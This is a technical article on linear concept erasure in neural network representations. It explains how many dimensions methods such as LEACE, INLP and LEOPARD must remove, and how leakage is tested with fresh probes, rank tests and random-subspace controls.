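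Contact is a two-class label, so removing one dimension is enough in the population. The experiment shows that the amount of information left after ten deletions can vary greatly with the coordinate system, so a rule that stops deleting when accuracy is near chance can give different counts. The experiment does not show how large the effect is for a typical change of coordinates, because Jin and colleagues chose maps that stretch the data.

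### How the labels limit the rank

The cross-covariance rank depends on the labels, though not on the choice of coordinates. For a two-class label it is at most one, however richly the network represents the concept. Suppose a representation has 100 coordinates, each equal to the label, 1 or −1, plus independent normal noise of the same variance. A probe could predict the label from any one of them, but the class centroids, (1, …, 1) and (−1, …, −1), differ along only one direction. Deleting that direction subtracts the average of all the coordinates from each one, which cancels the label completely and leaves only differences between noise terms.

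Splitting classes can raise the rank but never lower it. If a coarse label merges some classes of a finer one, each column of its cross-covariance matrix is a sum of columns of the finer matrix, so the coarse columns span no more dimensions than the fine ones. Splitting one class into m adds at most m−1 dimensions. For example, erasing the distinction between weekdays and weekends requires removing at most one dimension, while erasing the distinctions among all seven days can require removing six.

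### Seven days on a circle

If the days lie on a circle, erasing them takes fewer than six deletions. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors, c the centre and R the radius. The centroid of day j, for j from 0 to 6, is

μ_j = c + R[cos(2πj/7)u + sin(2πj/7)v].

If the days are equally common, column j of Σ_XZ is (μ_j − c)/7. Every column is a combination of u and v, so the rank is two.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with the days of the week and the months of the year each arranged in order. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They changed the day's position in a two-dimensional circular subspace and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted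 the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the one for another day.

A circle can be enough for this task without containing all the differences between the centroids. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect differences outside the circle. They studied word vectors learned from how often words appear near each other. If this frequency depends only on the number of months between two month names, the vectors consist of sine and cosine pairs. The first pair traces a circle once a year, the second twice, and so on. In their model, where the association between months decays exponentially with distance, the squared radius of the second circle is more than a quarter of the first's in the limit of many words.

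In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) found the first two circles in month vectors based on Wikipedia text. The median step from one month to the next was 31° on the first circle and 66° on the second, close to the predicted 30° and 60°. Erasing the months from these vectors therefore requires removing at least four dimensions. If an edit deleted only the first circle, a linear predictor could still distinguish January from April, which are on opposite sides of the second circle.

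Seven equally spaced days allow three such pairs, which together fill six dimensions, the same as k−1. The rank is two only if the second and third pairs are absent. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a circular arrangement of days in Llama-3.1-8B. The day centroids span six dimensions, so erasing them exactly would mean removing all six. However, averages over a limited set of prompts would rarely lie exactly in a plane, so the rank alone is not enough to tell how important the extra four dimensions are.

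The rank also does not show whether the network uses the space between the days, because seven separate clusters and a continuous ring can have the same seven centroids and therefore the same cross-covariance rank. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the representation towards the next day, which suggested a continuous circle of time. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved it by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Moving the representation up to halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but moving it the same distance in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. They concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle.

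### Counting probes in video models

Joseph and colleagues wanted to know whether video models represent motion in a few reusable variables, as a physics engine does. They made 392 short videos of a rolling ball, covering eight directions and seven speeds, with seven starting positions for each combination. They also used videos of physically possible and impossible events. For each variable, they ran a version of INLP until a new probe did little better than chance.

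The next table compares their counts at layer 8 of the 1,024-dimensional version of V-JEPA 2 with the limit on the cross-covariance rank.

| Variable | How the probe coded it | Limit on the rank | Dimensions from the probe count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Sine and cosine | 2 | 136 |
| Speed | One number | 1 | 28 |
| Possible or impossible | Two classes | 1 | 15 |

Even if we treat the eight directions as separate classes, removing seven dimensions is enough for linear guardedness.

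The counts also vary within the study. For direction, the count was 136 at layer 8, 66 at layer 10 and 120 at layer 11. In a separate experiment at layer 8, with 240 training videos, the probes reached the stopping threshold after 25 rounds, or 50 dimensions. The count was 400 in each of the last four layers. If each video contributed one averaged vector, as in the study's main probes, the 392 videos could not span 400 dimensions. The count of 400 may reflect a cap on the number of rounds.

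Jin and colleagues tested the same procedure on artificial data. They drew random angles and built four-dimensional vectors from the sine, the cosine and two noise variables, so that removing two dimensions was always enough. When the noise was separate from the sine and cosine, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs with 4,000 examples. When they added the noise to the sine and cosine and kept a copy of it in the other two coordinates, the procedure took an average of 5.75 rounds, with every run capped at eight. At two dimensions per round, that would be 11.5 dimensions, although the representation has only four. The count can exceed four because a new probe's weights may overlap with directions that earlier rounds already removed.

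Joseph and colleagues' other findings do not depend on the count. They found that linear probes could decode speed from the earliest layers, but could decode direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network. Around that depth, many units each responded most strongly to a particular direction of motion, and together these directions covered the full circle. Stretching the coordinates would change this pattern, but the network's own coordinates are special because its activation functions act on each unit separately. Jin and colleagues accept these findings as evidence about the network in its own coordinates.

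Joseph and colleagues also tried to change the direction that a probe would read from the vectors. They used probes trained on 240 videos to push the vectors of 103 other videos towards a target of 90°, then measured the result with a probe trained only on those 103 videos. The average error from the target was 82.9° before the edit, stayed above 50° with one to five probes, and fell to 11.9° with 20. The combined probe directions can therefore control what an independent probe reads. They also took the result as evidence that the model represents direction in many dimensions.

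This last conclusion does not follow, because editing along the directions of probe weights uses more dimensions than necessary. Pushing every video towards one angle is an edit of the form x → Px + b. If P is the LEACE matrix for the angle's sine and cosine, it removes at most two dimensions, and a least-squares probe fitted to the original vectors then gives the same output for every video. The constant b can set that output to the target angle. With exact means and covariances, two dimensions would be enough to control this probe. With only 103 videos and 1,024 dimensions, the probe in the experiment could have relied on many directions that matched the angle only by chance, which may be why the edit needed so many dimensions.

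The comparison between direction and physical plausibility has a similar limit. Joseph and colleagues found that the two sets of probe directions were almost perpendicular, with average angles of about 70° at most depths, and concluded that the model does not reuse direction to judge whether an event is possible. But an invertible map can change those angles without changing what any linear probe can predict. The overlap was also about the same as expected for random subspaces of the same size. This provides no evidence of sharing, but it does not rule out a shared variable that the probes weight differently.

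## How to choose the number of dimensions from data

The smallest number of dimensions an edit can remove to achieve linear guardedness is the rank of the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ. This rank is a property of the whole population of inputs, but researchers have only a sample, so they must estimate the class centroids. Errors in those estimates affect both the rank they compute and the directions they delete.

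### Why the sample rank is almost always k−1

Suppose the true centroids of three classes lie on a line, so removing one dimension is enough. The averages of finite samples differ from the true centroids by small random amounts, so they almost never lie exactly on a line, and the sample cross-covariance matrix almost always has rank two. For k classes, if the representation has at least k−1 dimensions and its values vary continuously, the sample rank is almost always k−1, even if the true rank is lower.

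The singular values of the sample matrix are more informative than its rank. If the true centroids do not differ in some direction, the corresponding singular value shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of inputs n grows. If they do differ, it converges to a positive value.

In high dimensions, noise alone can produce large singular values. Suppose a whitened representation has d dimensions and is unrelated to a numerical label with variance one. With n examples, the sample covariance between the label and each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the vector of all d covariances has a typical length of √(d/n). For d = 768 and n = 10,000, this length is about 0.28, although the true covariance is zero.

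For most labels, deleting all k−1 dimensions without looking for a lower rank is reasonable. If the true rank for 18 part-of-speech tags were 15, deleting 17 dimensions would remove only two more of BERT's 768 than necessary. A lower rank matters more when k is large compared with d, or when the aim is to find the rank itself, as with the days of the week on a circle.

### A statistical test for a lower rank

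Chen and Fang (2018), in *Improved Inference on the Rank of a Matrix*, developed a test for economics that also applies here. The hypothesis is that the true matrix has a rank of at most r. If s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_k are the singular values of the sample matrix, the test statistic is

T = n(s²_{r+1} + … + s²_k).

If the hypothesis is true, the true singular values after the first r are zero, and T is positive only because of sampling noise. The test estimates how large noise could make T by using a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement. It isn't enough to recompute T on each new sample, because the new samples vary around the original sample matrix, whose small singular values are already above zero. Chen and Fang's procedure is:

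1. Count the singular values that are at least n^(−1/4), up to a maximum of r. Call this number q.
2. For each bootstrap sample, subtract the original matrix from the new one and multiply by √n.
3. Restrict the result to the directions that remain after removing the first q singular directions on each side. Add up its squared singular values, leaving out the largest r − q.
4. Reject the hypothesis if T is larger than 95% of these sums.

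To estimate the rank, one can test r = 0, then r = 1, and so on, and stop at the first value that the test does not reject.

Many older tests assume that the true rank is not below r. Chen and Fang show that two well-known tests can reject too often or too rarely when the true rank is below r. Their own test also allows the errors in different entries to be exactly dependent, as they are in Σ_XZ, where the columns always add up to zero.

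The theory assumes that the sample grows while the matrix stays the same size, so it may be unreliable for a matrix with 768 rows and a few thousand inputs. With n = 10,000, the cutoff in the first step is 0.1, and noise of length 0.28 would exceed it. The cutoff also depends on the units of the data, so it makes sense to standardise the coordinates first. Even when the test works well and does not reject a low rank, the remaining differences may be nonzero but too small for the sample to detect.

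Some erasure methods use tests to select individual directions. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) runs these tests inside the loops that estimate the directions. One test compares how well a candidate direction predicts the unwanted concept with how well it predicts the main task.

### What remains after deleting only the leading directions

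The singular value decomposition writes the cross-covariance matrix as a sum:

Σ_XZ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s_k u_k v_kᵀ.

Orthogonally projecting out the directions u₁, …, u_m removes the first m terms and leaves the others unchanged. By Theorem 4.1 of *LEACE*, the edited representation guards the label only if the remaining singular values are all zero.

A small singular value does not mean that little information remains. Take three equally common classes in the plane with centroids at

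(−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.3).

The singular values of Σ_XZ are 0.47 along the horizontal axis and only 0.08 along the vertical axis, but deleting only the horizontal direction does not erase the concept. The first two classes still have an average vertical coordinate of 0, and the third has an average of 0.3. If the vertical coordinate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each class, a threshold at 0.15 separates the third class from the others with 99.9% accuracy.

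Whitening reveals the problem, because the vertical direction then has the larger singular value. If the horizontal coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, the whitened singular values are 0.54 for the vertical direction and 0.37 for the horizontal one. Anyone who truncates should therefore compare singular values after whitening and test what a new probe can still predict. SAL can stop at a large gap between singular values, but its published experiments offer little guidance on truncation for many classes because, as *LEACE* notes, they all used two-class labels and deleted at most two directions.

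### One dimension out of 1,024

Even when the number of dimensions is right, the estimated direction can be wrong. Jin and colleagues measured this error on artificial data with 1,024 independent normal coordinates, where the label depends only on whether the first coordinate is positive. Deleting that coordinate removes all information about the label, so one dimension is enough.

They estimated the difference between the class centroids from samples of various sizes and deleted that one direction. They then trained a fresh probe (a new classifier trained after the edit) on 2,000 other examples and tested it on 2,000 more. The middle column below shows the probe's average AUROC over ten runs. The last column shows the highest AUROC any linear score could reach, based on the approximate calculation that follows.

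| Examples used to estimate the direction | Fresh probe's AUROC | Highest possible linear AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 0.683 | 0.81 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 | 0.75 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 | 0.69 |

Deleting the first coordinate itself gave an AUROC of 0.499 at every sample size, so the leakage in the table comes entirely from estimation error.

The true centroids differ only in the first coordinate, and the squared distance between them is δ² = 8/π, or about 2.55. With n examples split equally between the classes, the estimated difference in each of the other 1,023 coordinates has variance 4/n. Together, these errors have an expected squared length of

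ν = 4 × 1,023/n.

With 100 examples, ν is about 41, so the estimated direction is mostly noise. After the edit deletes that direction, the squared distance between the true centroids is approximately

δ²ν/(δ² + ν).

This is 2.40 with 100 examples, hardly less than before the edit, and 0.43 with 8,000. The highest possible linear AUROC is

1/2 + (2/π) arcsin √(ν/(2(δ² + ν))).

When ν is small compared with δ², the squared distance that remains between the classes is close to ν, however far apart they were originally. He and colleagues derive the same pattern more generally, showing that for a strong concept, the squared difference that remains in whitened coordinates scales with d/n. A representation with twice as many dimensions therefore needs about twice as many examples for the same protection.

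The fresh probe did worse than the best linear score because it had only 2,000 training examples for 1,024 coordinates. An attacker with more data could recover more of the concept, so a low AUROC from a probe trained on so few examples is weak evidence of erasure.

### Hand contact in video features

Jin and colleagues found the same dependence on sample size in real representations from V-JEPA 2. They used images of hands, again labelled for contact with an object, and video clips that ended either at the moment of touch or half a second earlier. As in their stricter test with stretched coordinates, they fitted the edit on one set of data, trained a fresh probe on a second and tested the probe on a third, with no source videos shared between the sets.

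For the images, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.876 when LEACE was fitted on 100 examples to 0.647 with 6,000. For the clips, it fell from 0.927 with 100 to 0.626 with 4,000. With the largest fitting sets, the standard deviation across five data splits was below 0.014.

Each of these edits deleted a single direction, so the improvement came from estimating that direction more accurately. Leakage on new data does not necessarily mean that the edit should remove more dimensions. The experiments do not show whether the AUROC would reach 0.5 with unlimited data. It might not, because a linear score can rank one class above another even when their means are equal.

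### Shrinking the covariance estimate

LEACE also needs an estimate of the covariance matrix Σ_XX, which has more than half a million distinct entries when d = 1,024. In small samples, its smallest eigenvalues tend to be too low and its largest too high, so inverting the matrix can greatly magnify errors. Covariance shrinkage replaces the estimate with

(1 − λ)Σ̂_XX + λcI,

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and c is the average variance of the coordinates. Ledoit–Wolf and oracle approximating shrinkage (OAS) are two methods for choosing λ from the data. Jin and colleagues used both, and also raised very small eigenvalues to one ten-thousandth of the largest where necessary.

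LEACE deletes the same directions with or without shrinkage, because its formula gives PΣ_XZ = 0 for any invertible W, including one computed from the shrunken matrix. Shrinkage changes only the range of the projection. At λ = 1, the edit becomes an orthogonal projection, which for two classes is mean projection. Shrinkage can therefore limit unnecessary damage from a poor covariance estimate, but it cannot correct a poor estimate of the centroids.

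The covariance estimate can matter more in iterative methods that use it to convert a probe's weights into a direction of movement. When Jin and colleagues deleted one direction from the hand images, a fresh probe scored 0.827 with ordinary orthogonal deletion and 0.586 with an OAS covariance estimate. On the video clips, the scores were 0.924 and 0.811. The amount of data used to estimate the covariance still mattered. On a larger set of hand images, the score after one deletion was 0.838 with 200 images and 0.639 with all 17,206.

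### From the criterion to a fresh probe

Researchers first need to decide what the edit should prevent. Linear guardedness may not be enough if other people can train nonlinear classifiers on the representations or already know something about each input. Researchers should choose the criterion and the label set before looking at the results, because both can change the number of dimensions to remove.

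For linear guardedness, the next step is to compute the sample cross-covariance matrix and its singular values. The usual choice is to delete the matrix's whole column space, which has k−1 dimensions in most samples. Guarding the concept within each of m known subgroups, rather than across the whole dataset, can require deleting up to m(k−1) dimensions.

A one-step method such as LEACE, mean projection or full-rank SAL can then delete this space. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less computation, and adding LEACE if the control tests show it is needed. They also suggest removing outliers before computing the class means if the controls reveal a problem.

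Testing an edit requires at least three separate sets of data: one to fit the edit, one to train the probe and one to test the probe. Testing the edit on the data used to fit it is uninformative, because LEACE makes the sample centroids equal there by construction. Both He et al. and Jin et al. also kept all examples from the same patient, person or source video in the same set. Otherwise, a probe could recognise the source instead of the concept.

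The probe should also be tuned separately. He et al. trained both logistic regression and small neural networks, and used validation data to choose between them. In their stricter tests, Jin et al. chose a new regularisation penalty after each edit.

The test set must be large enough to distinguish chance from modest leakage. With 100 examples in each of two classes, an AUROC of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.58. Jin and colleagues describe a rule that stops removing dimensions when the interval lies between 0.45 and 0.55 at three successive ranks, but note that 200 examples are far too few for it. The rule would need just over 500 examples in total even if the measured AUROC were exactly 0.5.

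An AUROC below 0.5 can also be misread. After ten deletions with OAS, a probe on the video clips scored 0.447, so its ranking was partly reversed on the test data. Flipping the scores after seeing this result would raise the AUROC to 0.553 and make it look like leakage.

### Finding the cause of leakage

If a fresh probe beats chance, the cause determines whether deleting more dimensions would help.

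Too few examples are a likely cause of leakage when d/n is large. You can check this by refitting the edit on increasing amounts of data while keeping the probe's training and test sets fixed. If leakage keeps falling, more data should help. If it levels off, there is probably another cause.

Shifted data can cause leakage even when the original centroid estimates are accurate. Suppose we fit an edit on images from one hospital and use it at another, where the classes differ along another direction. Refitting the edit on a separate sample from the second hospital should remove most of the leakage. If the edit must work at both hospitals, it may need to delete both directions.

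Thresholding or ranking a probe's scores can reveal a concept even when linear guardedness holds. One can check for this by comparing the probe's cross-entropy on the test data with that of a constant prediction, and by comparing the probe's average scores between classes. If neither comparison shows a noticeable difference but accuracy or AUROC is above chance, the remaining information is of a kind that linear guardedness doesn't rule out. If that information matters, choosing the number of dimensions requires a different criterion.

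If a neural network can predict the concept after linear probes fail to, nonlinear leakage is likely. Training a separate probe in each subgroup can reveal leakage within subgroups. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports both checks. It finds that most methods still leak gender within professions in the biographies dataset, although they meet its limit on linear leakage overall. For known subgroups, the required number of dimensions can be calculated from their cross-covariance matrices instead of found by trial and error.

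### Random subspaces as controls

Amnesic probing uses random deletions as controls. These remove the same number of dimensions as the edit, but usually don't move the vectors the same distance. Jin and colleagues therefore used 20 ordinary random subspaces and another 20 chosen to match the variance of the targeted one. If an orthogonal projection or LEACE edit preserves the overall mean, the variance it removes equals the mean squared change in the vectors, so matching the variance also matches how far they move. Using many subspaces also gives a range of results to compare with the edit.

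They included two further controls. One deleted the leading principal components to show the effect of removing as much variance as possible. The other fitted the edit to randomly shuffled labels to show what the procedure deletes when there is no concept to find. The second control is especially useful with small samples, where much of an estimated difference between centroids may be noise.

If erasing part of speech hurts word prediction more than deleting random subspaces of matched rank and variance, the number of dimensions and the size of the edit are unlikely to explain the whole effect. The damage may still come from information correlated with part of speech.

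### When the target is nonlinear

There is no comparable bound based on the number of classes for nonlinear predictors, so choosing how many dimensions to remove means trading off protection against usefulness. For LEOPARD, Saillenfest and Lemberger write that no rank is best in every case and suggest two ways to choose one.

One way to choose the number of dimensions is to set a limit on acceptable leakage, such as a maximum probe accuracy on validation data, and remove the fewest dimensions that meet it. The other is to plot leakage and usefulness against the number of dimensions removed and look for a plateau, where removing more adds little protection.

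Their results for gender in BERT's representations of biographies illustrate this with the two-stage version of LEOPARD. After it removed 618 dimensions, new classifiers predicted gender with 55.9% accuracy and profession with 65.5%. Removing another 100 lowered gender accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points but profession accuracy by 11.4. If the limit for gender accuracy were 56%, removing 618 dimensions would be enough, and the small further drop in gender accuracy is another reason to stop there.

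The best number of dimensions to remove also depends on what the user wants to improve. The typical gap between how often a classifier recognised the professions of men and women was 0.156 before editing, 0.104 after LEOPARD removed 418 dimensions and 0.106 after it removed 518. A user who cares only about this gap has little reason to remove the extra 100 dimensions.

A user can also first set a limit on acceptable damage, as Avitan and colleagues did for the loss in control accuracy, and then choose the edit with the least leakage within that limit. Either way, the data used to choose the edit should be separate from the data used for the final result.

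### Extra dimensions as a safety margin

Centroid estimates are never exact, so the first deletion can miss some information about the concept. Deleting a few more dimensions than the theory requires can reduce this leakage if the extra directions contain the missed information, but those directions are hard to find.

The original sample cannot supply further directions to delete if the edit has already made its centroids equal, because nonzero weights then cannot lower the loss of a linear probe fitted to that sample with a convex loss. New data can reveal what the edit missed, but they could also be used to improve the original estimate. In the synthetic example, 8,000 examples could be split into two halves, with one direction estimated from each half and both deleted. By the same approximate calculation, this removes one more dimension than deleting the single direction estimated from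 all 8,000 examples, but leaves the true centroids just as far apart.

Deleting random directions helps even less. Each deletion removes on average about 1/1,024 of the remaining squared distance between the centroids, so 100 deletions reduce it by only about 10%.

Removing many extra dimensions as a margin can also do far more harm than the leakage it is meant to prevent. After Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used LEACE or mean projection to erase dependency labels from BERT, a probe still identified 14.3% of the labels, compared with 11.4% for always guessing the most common one. INLP removed hundreds more dimensions, which reduced this to 9.7% but destroyed most of BERT's ability to predict words.

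Removing extra dimensions makes more sense when they correspond to a known risk. If a concept points in different directions at three hospitals, deleting all three directions protects against differences that pooling the data could hide. When leakage would be very harmful and the task still works after larger edits, removing more dimensions as a safety margin may also be worth testing. Removing the extra directions should reduce leakage on held-out data more than removing random directions of matched variance, and any loss in task accuracy should be acceptable.
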